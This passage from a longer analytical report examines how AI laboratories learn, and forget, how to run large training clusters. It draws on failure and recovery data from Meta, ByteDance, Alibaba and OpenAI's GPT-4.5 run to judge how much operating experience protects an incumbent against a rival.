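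The loss may also jump when no hardware is broken. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters. Several times the loss rose and did not recover, so the engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint with smaller weight updates. Two internal measurements went wrong along with the loss, and the engineers used them to choose the checkpoint. They also tried a different method of updating the weights, but switched back when progress stalled.

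### How operators find the fault and restart

Restarting a job does little good if the broken machine is still in it. Wan and colleagues describe how ByteDance has automated most of the search for such machines. Software checks the network, GPUs and operating systems every few seconds. It detects a lost GPU in about 10 seconds, whereas waiting for the job to time out takes about 10 minutes. If a warning clearly points to one machine, the software replaces it at once. For a network fault, it waits for a second warning, because links often recover by themselves.

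When the cause of a fault is unclear, the software stops the job and tests the machines. If they all pass, it restarts the job in case the fault was temporary. If the job fails again, the software goes back to the previous version of the code, in case a recent change introduced a bug. If that fails too, it replays the job on small groups of machines.

The replay can find a machine that makes only occasional errors. One of ByteDance's examples has 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The software first divides them into six groups of consecutive numbers, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups them so that each group contains every sixth machine, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups.

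When a job hangs, the software compares what each process was doing when the job stopped. Most healthy machines will have stopped at the same point in the program, so any that stopped elsewhere may be faulty. ByteDance then removes the whole group of machines that contains them, typically eight on a 9,600-GPU job, although only one or two are usually faulty. Removing a few healthy machines wastes much less computing time than leaving thousands of GPUs idle while engineers look for the exact cause. In one case, engineers needed several days of stress tests to trace the problem to two machines with defective GPUs.

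Across 19 jobs on 9,600 or more GPUs, ByteDance resolved about a third of failures by replacing a machine right after a warning, 23 percent by retrying and 9 percent by restoring older code. Only 1.23 percent needed the group replay, which would be two cases if the total was 163 failures, the smallest number that fits these percentages. Operators therefore get plenty of practice replacing machines but very little diagnosing the hardest faults, even at a company that often runs jobs this large.

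### How failures limit a run

The run's 419 unexpected stops in 54 days averaged one every 3.1 hours. Wan and colleagues give 2.78 hours between hardware failures in the same run, but that is the average for all 466 stops, including the planned ones. If each GPU were as likely to stop the job on a larger cluster, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 30 minutes.

Suppose saving a checkpoint halts training for a time C, failures come every M minutes on average, and a restart takes R. If operators save every T minutes, saving uses up a share C/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which costs a further share T/(2M). The sum of these two is smallest when

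T = √(2CM)

and the total share of time lost, including restarts, is then about

loss = √(2C/M) + R/M

If a checkpoint takes one minute and a restart takes ten, the best interval between checkpoints on a cluster like Llama 3's, which averages 186 minutes between interruptions, is about 19 minutes, and the cluster loses about 16 percent of its running time. On 100,000 GPUs, with an average of about 30 minutes between interruptions, the loss is about 59 percent.

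The second figure is too high. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) use a similar approximation for two clusters at Meta and say that it holds only if the restart time plus half the checkpoint interval is much shorter than the time between failures. On the larger cluster, that sum would be about 14 minutes, nearly half of M. If failures come at random, including during restarts, an exact calculation gives losses of about 15 percent on the smaller cluster and 45 percent on the larger one.

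Better practice could prevent most of that loss. If saving a checkpoint halted training for one second instead of a minute, and a restart took three minutes instead of ten, a job on 100,000 GPUs would lose only about 13 percent of its time. Such a short halt seems achievable, because ByteDance cut the halt from 13 seconds to 0.02 in a test on 16,384 GPUs. It did this by copying each machine's state into its own memory and a partner's while the network was idle, instead of sending it to remote storage.

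Restarts are harder to shorten because parts of them take longer on a bigger cluster. All the GPUs have to reconnect to one another, which took Meta 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, using a version of NCCL it had modified to start faster. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case where connecting just 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds. A newcomer with only the standard software could therefore lose much more time per failure than the formula assumes.

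Salpekar and colleagues report that on about 100,000 GPUs, Meta had a failure every 18 minutes and needed up to 10 minutes to recover, which would leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, for useful training. To keep one failure from stopping the whole cluster, Meta divides the GPUs into 10 to 20 groups, each of which holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. When a machine fails, only its group stops. That group later copies the current state from a healthy one and rejoins. According to Salpekar and colleagues, this reduces the stall to 3 minutes and raises effective training time to 80 percent. They tested the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs, so they are extrapolating when they say that the design does no significant harm.

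*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes having groups of machines hold some of one another's data, so that when one fails, the others can finish the training step. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, this cut training time by 40 to 50 percent compared with ordinary duplication. Both designs are public, but a rival would still have to build them and get them to work.

### Runs, GPU-hours or failures

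Estimates of how fast laboratories learn depend on what counts as experience. ByteDance ran 778,135 training jobs in three months and recorded about 55,000 incidents, including manual restarts, but its lessons about the largest jobs came from only 19 jobs. The two Meta clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied ran 4 million jobs in 11 months. Over 90 percent of those jobs needed less than one server, and under 1 percent used around 4,000 GPUs.

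GPU-hours seem to be the best measure of experience with broken hardware. Kokolis and colleagues found that above about 32 GPUs, the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. A thousand small jobs should therefore produce about as many broken GPUs as one big job with the same total GPU-hours, and operators can learn to replace them just as well. A rival that had run only small jobs might already be good at replacing broken GPUs.

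Other faults appear only in large jobs. *MegaScale* reports that identical jobs on tens of thousands of GPUs ran at different speeds, which had not happened in smaller experiments. Wan and colleagues say that some bugs do not show up in small tests. For faults like these, the number of large runs may be a better measure of experience, and even a leading laboratory has done few.

But engineers can get some of this practice without a large run. Before its cluster of about 100,000 GPUs was ready, Meta built a program that simulated a job of that size on ordinary processors. Engineers found that the step for determining which groups of machines were still working would take 9 seconds. They cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the step later took the same time on the real cluster. Meta also deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in jobs that used only hundreds of GPUs, to test a tool for finding faulty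 servers. The tool identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. A rival could use both methods before its own large cluster was finished.

Some of what operators learn is which particular machines are unreliable. Kokolis and colleagues searched two Meta clusters for servers that kept causing failures despite passing the usual checks, and found 40. In the larger cluster, these servers were 1.2 percent of the total but affected 13 percent of daily jobs. Finding and replacing them reduced the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14 percent to 4 percent. The list of bad servers would be useless to a thief, but a rival could compile its own, since Meta set its criteria using 28 days of records.

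Researchers on those clusters had also been avoiding servers they believed, from past experience, were bad. Their choices did not correlate strongly with which servers actually failed. At least for identifying bad servers, failure records seem to be more useful than operators' intuition.

The measured learning rate depends heavily on the unit of experience. Training OPT-175B took about 105 restarts after hardware failures, at least 35 of them manual. Over 54 days of Llama 3 training, only three of 419 unexpected stops needed significant manual intervention. If these were Meta's only two runs, the share of failures that needed a person fell by 98 percent per doubling of runs, 81 percent per doubling of failures handled, or 62 percent per doubling of GPU-hours. All three rates are far above the roughly 20 percent typical of factories, but none is a credible forecast, because a curve through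 two points fits perfectly whatever caused the change.

### Meta from OPT to 100,000 GPUs

The clearest sign of improvement at Meta is the drop in the share of failures that needed manual intervention, from about a third to fewer than one in a hundred. Zhang and colleagues counted every manual restart, while the Llama 3 figure includes only significant interventions, so the improvement was probably smaller than these figures suggest. But Meta says that automation handled the rest of the Llama 3 stops, on a cluster more than 16 times as large. This looks like organizational learning, much of which Meta has turned into software. A rival that stole the software along with the recipe would get a good part of the benefit.

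Training also became more stable. The OPT-175B engineers kept changing settings to rescue their run, whereas the Llama 3 run had few jumps in the loss and needed no intervention to correct them. Meta attributes this to the training recipe. If Meta is right, anyone who steals the recipe also gets what Meta learned about stability.

The failure rate itself is less convincing as evidence of learning, because it can vary widely within a single cluster. At the usual eight GPUs per server, OPT-175B had about 14 hardware failures per 1,000 servers per day. Llama 3 had 3.8 unexpected stops by the same measure, and the job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3. But in one of the two clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 within 11 months. A driver bug and a batch of bad network links pushed it up. A new check also made the rate appear to rise by detecting failures that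 had probably been happening all along. The other cluster had the same design and operator, but its rate averaged 2.3, compared with 6.5 for the first. Differences in their workloads may explain the gap.

Experience may have little effect on how often GPUs break. *FFTrainer* says that a GPU typically runs for 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures. Meta's GPUs were about as reliable when it trained Llama 3, with one GPU-related stop for every 86,000 GPU-hours.

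The reliability that Meta had achieved on 32,000 GPUs did not fully carry over to its largest cluster. A failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs is 6.4 per 1,000 servers per day, nearly three times the rate on 32,000. At the earlier rate, failures would have been about 50 minutes apart, and with 10-minute recoveries Meta would have made progress 80 percent of the time even without the new design. One possible reason for the increase is that the cluster, which was spread over several buildings, had more that could go wrong.

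### ByteDance and Alibaba

ByteDance's effective training time was over 90 percent in the *MegaScale* run, which lasted several weeks and restarted more than 100 times. It rose to as much as 97 percent in a three-month run that Wan and colleagues describe, but that run was slightly smaller and used a newer generation of GPUs. Both figures are imprecise, since "over 90 percent" could mean 94 and "up to 97 percent" is a peak. The gain in useful time could be anywhere from almost zero to about 8 percent.

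There is better evidence of improvement within single runs. ByteDance started two training jobs with a simple version of its code and kept improving it while they ran. GPU efficiency rose by 25 percent over the course of one job and 58 percent over the other. The second job trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text, and its code needed much more custom work. Someone who stole the finished code would get these gains immediately, at least on similar chips, but someone who stole the code at the start of the run would have to repeat the work.

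The mixture-of-experts job also had incidents more often. Its operators resolved 125 in one month, compared with 175 in three months for the other job, although ByteDance ran both on the same cluster. Late in both runs, effective training time dipped after engineers added a long-input feature they had never used before. ByteDance's general experience evidently did not prevent problems with new code.

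Alibaba provides the best before-and-after comparison. Dong and colleagues followed a job that used 2,400 GPUs to train a 175-billion-parameter model. In June 2023, the job lost 31.19 percent of its time to errors. In December, after Alibaba installed new fault-finding software, it lost 1.16 percent. Errors became 3.33 times less frequent because Alibaba identified and improved the most fragile components. That alone would have reduced the lost time to about 9 percent. The remaining eightfold reduction came from losing less time per error.

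Diagnosis was the biggest problem in June, when finding a faulty machine could take hours or days. But a quarter of the lost time came from losing work done since the last checkpoint. Users rarely saved their progress because they had not expected so many errors. By December they could save every 10 minutes. A beginner can learn to save often from one bad run, or from a few minutes of reading a paper like Alibaba's.

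### What the gains are worth

Effective training time cannot exceed 100 percent, so a laboratory that already recovers well from failures has little room to improve it. The last column of the table shows how long each operator would take to finish a training run that would last 90 days without interruptions. The companies measure effective training time in slightly different ways, so small differences between their figures mean little.

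| Operator and source | GPUs | Effective training time | Days for 90 days of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, June 2023 (Dong and colleagues) | 2,400 | 69% | 131 |
| Alibaba, December 2023 (Dong and colleagues) | 2,400 | 99% | 91 |
| ByteDance (*MegaScale*) | over 10,000 | over 90% | under 100 |
| ByteDance (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | up to 97% | 93 or more |
| Meta (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 16,384 | over 90% | under 100 |
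| Meta (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 32,000 | 95–97% | 93–95 |
| Meta, whole job restarts (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 100,000 | 44%, calculated | 205 |
| Meta, one group restarts (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 100,000 | 80% | 113 |

The published improvements save about a week per run on clusters of 10,000 to 30,000 GPUs. Alibaba saved 40 days by going from beginner to expert at a smaller scale. The new design saves about three months on 100,000 GPUs, so a rival using older methods at that scale would be at a serious disadvantage.

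It is less certain that practice produced these savings. All three companies also had money to spend on the problem. Alibaba keeps 8 spare servers for every 128 and improved its cooling. New GPU generations tend to have more faults, so some of Alibaba's improvement may have come from the hardware maturing. Free software also improved, and Meta diagnosed many Llama 3 faults with a recording tool built into PyTorch. A company that had never run a large job could have benefited from each of these.

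Still, the engineers seem to have learned from practice what to build. Alibaba's fault-finding software targets its clusters' four most common kinds of error, and Meta redesigned its training system after measuring how long restarts took on 98,000 GPUs. The engineers had to see the failures before they could fix them, and it would be surprising if they retained none of that knowledge. Premise 1 is therefore probably true, although no company has published data on enough runs to show how much it improves with each one.

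These figures also omit the most expensive mistakes. Effective training time does not show whether a laboratory abandoned a run, or whether a run that went smoothly produced a poor model, and companies rarely publish papers about such failures. If experienced laboratories avoid them more often than beginners do, these records omit the most valuable part of what those laboratories have learned.

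## Why experienced laboratories still struggle at a new scale

OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and spent about a year preparing before it began training GPT-4.5. Even so, progress was so slow at first that the engineers expected the run to take two years, and most of them guessed wrong about the cause of a persistent bug. Experience from smaller runs may protect an incumbent less than its record suggests, although a beginner might have done much worse.

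### The GPT-4.5 run

The fullest public account of the run is a conversation that OpenAI recorded in April 2025 between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three of the people who trained the model. Because they were discussing their own company's product in public, they had more reason to describe solved problems than unsolved ones.

According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary with quotations, the project began about two years before the conversation, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. The team wanted roughly a tenfold step up from GPT-4 and did several very large "de-risking" runs to expose problems before the real run. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *Behind GPT-4.5*, an AI-assisted column about the conversation, that these trials started from GPT-4's setup and added changes one at a time, to catch any that helped a small model but did nothing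 for a large one or made it worse. Six to nine months before the launch, researchers and systems engineers also began designing the model and the computing system together, so that each would suit the other.

OpenAI still started the run with problems it knew about. One speaker said the company almost always launches "with a lot of unresolved issues", because the alternative is an unreasonable delay. This is probably sensible, since an idle cluster is expensive and some faults appear only when the whole cluster is running. But it means even an experienced laboratory's plan includes a long period of repairs.

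Lockwood quotes a speaker who remembered the estimated finish on the team's status tracker moving from two years away to "something tangible" as engineers fixed the worst problems. By the speakers' dates, training started around spring 2024, and OpenAI released the model at the end of February 2025. The run therefore lasted about ten months at most, so its average pace was at least double the pace behind the first estimate.

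Some of the early trouble came from the hardware, which failed often at first, as new generations of chips usually do, and much less as the team learned how it worked. The larger cluster also produced more kinds of failure, including some that, according to Hamamoto, the equipment's makers had never seen before OpenAI encountered them. Rare faults are more likely to appear on a larger cluster. A fault that strikes one GPU in 50,000 each year would appear twice a year on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs but only about once a decade on a cluster of 5,000, so an operator could run the smaller cluster for years without learning that the fault exists.

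### The bug with the fewest votes

For part of the run, the job crashed about once every hundred or thousand steps. At that rate, the team could easily have restarted the job each time and ignored the cause. They also had several other open bugs, whose symptoms seemed unrelated.

The engineers voted on the likely cause, and the correct answer got the fewest votes. The bug was in torch.sum, the function for adding numbers in PyTorch, a free software library that much of the industry uses for training. OpenAI mostly wrote its own programs for the GPUs and used PyTorch's standard functions only in unusual cases. On certain data, torch.sum ran code that most users never reach and accessed the wrong part of memory. An engineer found the error by reading through the code, and correcting it fixed the other bugs too.

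The vote was reasonable, because new code that only OpenAI used was a more likely cause than a basic function that many other people had tested. On most jobs that reasoning would have saved time, but here it led the engineers to look in the wrong places.

Their experience helped in other ways. They had built tools that could tell a hardware fault from corrupted data or a coding mistake, and they refused to tolerate even rare crashes. A beginner might have kept restarting, which could have been harmful because the bug also produced wrong results without an error message, according to *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the conversation by the software company Weights & Biases.

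### Why GPT-4 became easier to repeat

One member of the team estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, while GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. GPT-4 surely needed far more than ten people the first time, but these figures don't measure how much easier it has become to train, because they describe different models. Weights & Biases reports that the system built for GPT-4.5 could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people and greater stability.

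The estimate is for people who already know OpenAI's software, and it probably leaves out those who wrote that software and those who keep the cluster running. Newer chips must also account for some of the reduction, since faster chips mean fewer machines to maintain. Still, the estimate is good evidence that OpenAI had turned much of what it learned from GPT-4 into tools and routines that a few people could use.

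Much less of that experience applied to GPT-4.5. OpenAI had to change how it stored and moved the model's state, and had to train across several clusters at once. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said the GPT-4.5 system was "at the edge of what we could keep up with". For another tenfold increase in scale, he wanted engineers to design the model and its method of surviving failures together, so that staff would spend less time keeping the run going.

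OpenAI's experience therefore made training at the old scale easy to repeat but did not fully prepare the company for the next scale. The evidence for the second point is weaker because the chips were also new, and a laboratory that moved to them without making its runs any bigger would have had some of the same trouble.

### Good operation and disappointing models

A late or weak model does not show that a laboratory struggled to operate its cluster. The research may have been poor, or the laboratory may have lacked data or chips.

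GPT-4.5 had a mixed reception. Fortune (2025) reported that on the day of its release, OpenAI stated in its technical paper that it was not a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of ability, and then deleted the line. OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. None of this suggests that the cluster was badly run. The team said that the lack of better data had become a tighter limit than computing power, at least in some areas, and that the model improved about as much as OpenAI's forecasts had implied.

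The two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are also a poor measure of operating trouble. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the gap was long because the company had been working on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Chen had a reason to favor that explanation, but OpenAI did release such models during that time. The two-year estimate on the status tracker is better evidence of operating trouble because it depended on how fast the cluster was working.

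Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a clearer case of a disappointing model. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* gives its size as nearly two trillion parameters, with 288 billion active at a time. Meta first planned to release it in April 2025, then in June, and then in "fall or later", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). Engineers were struggling to make it much better than earlier models, and senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team.

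Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model Behemoth, says WSJ* reports that "training challenges" had limited the model's performance, which could mean failing machines, unstable settings or a poor choice of design. Meta did finish training the model, but Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*, citing the New York Times, says the company delayed its release because it performed poorly in internal tests. Testing stopped after Meta set up a new research laboratory, and by August 2025 the company had abandoned Behemoth and was developing another model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again*.

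*SemiAnalysis on Meta's Project Prometheus* (TBPN Digest, 2025) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis blamed the model's design. By this account, Meta made poor choices about attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the parts of a text to one another, and about how the model selects which of its parts to use. These are research decisions, and even a flawless cluster would not have corrected them.

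Meta's engineers may have published figures that support this view. The job on about 32,000 GPUs that Salpekar and colleagues described trained a two-trillion-parameter model, so the model was probably Behemoth. If so, the cluster made useful progress 95 to 97 percent of the time while training a model that Meta never released. Operating experience would then have been worth very little without good research. But the job used only about twice as many GPUs as Llama 3, so Behemoth is weak evidence about what happens when a laboratory makes a large jump in scale.

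*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) describes Meta as falling behind despite seemingly unlimited resources, so lack of money was not the reason. Departures may have been to blame, since TBPN Digest's *Meta delays Llama 4 Behemoth as 11 of 14 researchers leave* (2025) reports that most of a small Llama team had left. But those 14 people cannot have been everyone who worked on models of this size, and the ones who left were researchers, so Meta may have kept most of its skill in running clusters while losing some of its judgment about what to train.

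The evidence of operating trouble is stronger for Meta's cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, because engineers there measured failures directly and nobody has to infer them from a disappointing product. Each server failed nearly three times as often as on the 32,000-GPU job. In *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026) also accuse the company's infrastructure teams of over-engineered technology and strange hardware choices. Those would be failures of management and purchasing, which can waste a lot of money without making anyone worse at running a training job.

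The evidence on other companies mostly concerns their results or their chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* judged in July 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was worse at coding than Anthropic's Opus models, but a coding comparison can't show whether the training run went badly. It also says the Chinese laboratories have too little computing power to reach the frontier. DeepSeek's reported trouble with Huawei's chips involved unfamiliar hardware more than unfamiliar scale. The same article says that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, sells Anthropic and Google $26 billion worth of GPUs a year. If SpaceXAI's own models lag, a shortage of chips is very unlikely to be the reason, but research, data and operation remain possible causes.

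GPT-4.5 and Meta's largest cluster are therefore the only two of these cases that show much about operating experience at a new scale.

### Would a beginner do worse?

OpenAI had good tools, a year of trials and people who had trained GPT-4, but its GPT-4.5 run still started at less than half the pace it needed. A rival without those advantages might have done much worse, and might never have found the torch.sum bug.

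The other reading is that each new scale makes part of the incumbent's experience useless. OpenAI had to replace much of its system, and its engineers' instincts about the bug were wrong. On this reading, a rival training a model of the same size at the same time would have been closer to OpenAI than the two companies' track records suggested.

These readings are compatible, because the first is about how hard the job is and the second is about how much the incumbent's experience helps with it. To illustrate, suppose the incumbent has eight units of experience at the old scale and the rival has one. At the new scale, each keeps some share of its old experience and adds one unit for its first job there. The table assumes a learning rate of 20 percent and sets a complete beginner's effort at 100.

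| Share of old experience that carries over | Incumbent's effort | Rival's effort | Rival's extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 49 | 80 | 62% |
| A quarter | 70 | 93 | 33% |
| None | 100 | 100 | 0% |

When less experience carries over to the new scale, both organizations struggle more, but the gap between them narrows. The rival is still worse off than the incumbent unless no experience carries over.

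Even if a new scale wipes out most of the incumbent's advantage, a rival may face a longer delay, because the work itself takes longer. Suppose that finding and fixing faults takes the incumbent one month at the old scale, where all its experience applies. A rival that needs 62 percent longer loses about 19 days. If the same work takes the incumbent six months at the new scale, a rival that needs only 33 percent longer loses about two months.

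The share of experience that carries over to a new scale is unknown. Benkard estimated 70 percent for two versions of one airliner, but there is no evidence that this figure applies to training runs. The GPT-4.5 account suggests that general methods, such as testing one change at a time and taking rare crashes seriously, carried over well, while knowledge of particular faults and where to look for them carried over less well. If this is typical, an established laboratory keeps the part of its experience that is hardest to copy from files.

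### How to tell the readings apart

The most useful comparison would measure how long a veteran laboratory and a newcomer each take to reach a steady pace after launching jobs of the same size on the same chips. Old experience would clearly matter at the new scale if the veteran took one month and the newcomer six, but it would not matter much if both took about four months.

Comparing runs that laboratories choose for themselves is less informative, because experienced laboratories attempt harder ones. An experienced laboratory can have more trouble than a new one and still be far more skilled. For example, OpenAI's difficulties with a tenfold increase in scale don't show that it was worse at training than a company that easily trained a model the size of GPT-4.

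A laboratory could use its own fault records to estimate how much past experience helps with a new run, even without a second laboratory for comparison. Engineers could mark each fault in the new run as familiar or new and add up the time lost to each kind. Suppose a run loses 1,000 hours, 800 of them to faults that nobody there has seen before. Past runs would have prepared the operators for only a fifth of the trouble, unless their general skill also helped them fix the new faults faster. Engineers could check this by comparing how quickly veterans and recent recruits solved unfamiliar faults. Laboratories probably have much of this information, but they have little reason to publish it.

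If a second run at the new scale went much more smoothly than the first, being even one run ahead would be valuable, however little the older runs helped. OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5, did not test this because it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI focused on post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning, because it gave better returns. OpenAI could not readily expand that stage to the size of the GPT-4.5 run in the time available.

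New entrants might also help show whether a jump in scale weakens the advantage of experience, as they did when memory chips moved to a new generation. If newcomers to AI tended to catch up just after a jump in the size of training runs, the jump probably weakened the experienced laboratories' advantage. If they caught up between jumps, when everyone was repeating the same kind of run, practice at a settled scale would be the more likely explanation. Access to chips would complicate this comparison, since newcomers often enter just after buying the latest hardware.

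### Copying last year's model or matching the next

A rival that copies last year's model is attempting a task the incumbent has already made easier. As with ByteDance's code, a thief would gain more by stealing OpenAI's GPT-4.5 code after the training run ended. On the first day of the run, the code still depended on the faulty torch.sum function, and the chips were less reliable than they later became.

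The rival may also get a record of how the loss fell during the original run. If its own loss is close to the incumbent's after 20,000 steps, it can ignore an alarm that would have worried the first team. If the two loss curves have diverged, it can see roughly when something went wrong. The team that trained GPT-4.5 had forecasts to compare with, but no earlier record, because nobody had yet completed the same run.

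These advantages do not make a beginner one of the five to ten people who could retrain GPT-4. Last year's scale may be entirely new to the rival, and its cluster will have faults that the stolen files do not cover. But because the rival knows that the recipe works, it can tell whether an unfamiliar problem is specific to its own cluster.

A rival that wants to match the incumbent's next model has much less to copy. The stolen recipe may describe an approach that the incumbent is about to change, and the incumbent has not yet found the faults that will appear at the larger scale. Both would face those faults for the first time, so the rival's disadvantage might be proportionally smaller. The rival would still need an equally large cluster, as well as good judgment about what to train, and Meta apparently lacked that judgment with Behemoth. It might also practise the wrong skills. A company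 that spent 2025 learning to pre-train at the scale of GPT-4.5 would have prepared for a larger run than OpenAI used for GPT-5, and would have had less practice at the post-training that OpenAI was expanding.

Copying is easier, but it produces an older model. If a rival takes nine months to reproduce a year-old model, that model will be 21 months old when the rival finishes, and the incumbent may have released several better ones by then.

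## Whether AI laboratories forget

An incumbent stays ahead of a rival only if it keeps the experience that put it there. Credible estimates of how much of their accumulated experience aircraft and ship producers lose in a year range from none to about half. AI laboratories lose staff, replace their chips, rewrite their software and sometimes go more than a year between very large pre-training runs, and any of these could make them lose experience. The most direct evidence that a laboratory has forgotten something is a single remark by an OpenAI executive.

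### Departures

All 11 of Elon Musk's co-founders at xAI have reportedly left the company. Kyle Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, moved to OpenAI in mid-2024, according to Fortune (2026). Three others had left by January 2026. The remaining seven, including Manuel Kroiss, who led the pre-training team, left between 10 February and 27 March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). About a dozen senior engineers had also left by mid-March, when Fortune (2026) reported that the loss of talent had stalled the company's biggest AI project.

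It is unclear how much operating experience they took with them. Kosic, Kroiss and the chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, had jobs close to the training runs, but other founders worked on reasoning or image generation. Nearly two years after Kosic left, xAI still had one of the world's largest training clusters, with more than 200,000 GPUs, so it evidently didn't depend on him alone to run one.

xAI's later models may not settle the question either. In March, Musk wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, as Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports. If its next training runs go badly, the rebuilding could be the cause, and if they go well, the old methods may not have been worth remembering.

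At Meta, 11 of the 14 researchers in a small Llama team had left by 2025. If they were all equally experienced and left steadily over two years, the team's experience would have shrunk by about 6 percent a month, which makes λ 0.94, a little below Benkard's estimate for Lockheed. This assumes that everything the team knew was in its members' heads. If half of it was in code or in the habits of colleagues who stayed, λ would be about 0.98.

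People who leave one laboratory may take their experience to another, as Kosic did by joining OpenAI. When a veteran moves from the incumbent to a rival, the gap between them narrows both because the incumbent loses experience and because the rival gains it. When an engineer retires or a file disappears, the rival gains nothing.

### New chips and rewritten software

An engineer may remember how to diagnose a fault that no longer occurs because the chips have been replaced. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball 2025), an analysis of Google's AI chips, puts the economic life of a GPU cluster at four to five years. If a laboratory replaces a fifth to a quarter of its chips each year, and knowledge of their particular faults becomes useless once they are gone, that part of its experience loses about 2 percent of its value a month. The loss is probably faster for the largest runs, since laboratories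 tend to move those to the newest chips first.

Some laboratories also switch to a different kind of chip. According to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic trained its Sonnet and Opus 4.5 models on several types of hardware, including Google's TPUs, and has since arranged to use a million more TPUs. Google does not offer its best software tools for these chips to outside customers. Anthropic could manage without them partly because it employed former Google engineers who already knew the TPU system, so it did not have to learn everything about the chips by trial and error.

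Rewriting software has a similar effect. When OpenAI changed how it managed the model's state for GPT-4.5, its engineers' knowledge of the old method lost much of its value. OpenAI presumably also dropped some of the automatic checks written for the old code.

Obsolescence and forgetting both lower λ in the forgetting equation, but they affect the barrier differently. Suppose the incumbent has eight units of experience and the rival has one. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the rival needs 95 percent more effort for the same job. If departures halve the incumbent's stock of experience, the rival's extra effort falls to 56 percent. If the people who left also bring the rival one unit, it falls to 25 percent. But if neither company forgets anything and both switch to a chip so different that their experience is useless, the rival's disadvantage disappears.

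The incumbent can reduce forgetting by paying people to stay, writing more down, or running large jobs more often. It can stop its experience from becoming obsolete only by keeping its old chips and software, which would cost more than the experience is worth.

A thief doesn't always benefit when the incumbent's skills become obsolete, though. If export controls limit a rival to older chips, it may have to follow a stolen recipe on the hardware the recipe was written for. It then needs the skills that the incumbent no longer uses, and learning them takes as long as it would have before the incumbent upgraded. Old incident logs would be more useful to this rival than to the incumbent that wrote them.

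### The gap between OpenAI's large runs

Patel and colleagues claimed in November 2025 that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the last frontier model to come from a full-scale OpenAI pre-training run that was both "successful" and "broadly deployed". The claim depends on those two qualifiers, because OpenAI completed GPT-4.5 and released it in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, so it was full-scale. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Runs Back to Scaling Laws* repeated the claim without either qualifier, which made it false.

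Still, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 were released 14 months apart. GPT-5 came out between them but probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI did not release another fully retrained base model until GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. SemiAnalysis also calls GPT-5.5 the company's first increase in pre-training scale since the "failed" GPT-4.5, though it jokes that a model code-named Garlic "doesn't count". A laboratory that lost experience at Lockheed's rate for 14 months would keep about 56 percent of it. At the learning rates Benkard estimated along with that rate of forgetting, the laboratory's next run would take roughly 40 to 50 percent more work than if it had forgotten nothing.

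OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, has described what sounds like forgetting. In a podcast quoted by Analytics India Magazine, he said that after two years of concentrating on reasoning, the company had "lost a little bit of muscle" in other areas, including pre-training, and was now rebuilding it. He may have meant that OpenAI had lost skill, or that fewer people and GPUs were working on pre-training, which it could reverse by moving them back. Google's Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI's models when he spoke, and it was more comfortable to say that OpenAI had been busy elsewhere than that it had tried and failed.

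In another account, OpenAI's difficulties came before the gap. The Decoder, citing a report by The Information on a memo from Sam Altman, says that OpenAI focused on reasoning models because it had struggled to make progress in pre-training. It also says that some optimizations stopped working as OpenAI scaled up GPT-5, and that the company was developing a model code-named Shallotpeat partly to fix bugs in its pre-training. If that order is right, the difficulties led to the gap, though the gap may then have made them worse.

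Laboratories also had economic reasons to skip a very large run, so one that had forgotten nothing might have made the same choice. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a laboratory reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies had to divide their chips between pre-training, post-training and serving customers, and didn't have enough of them in one place for a much bigger run.

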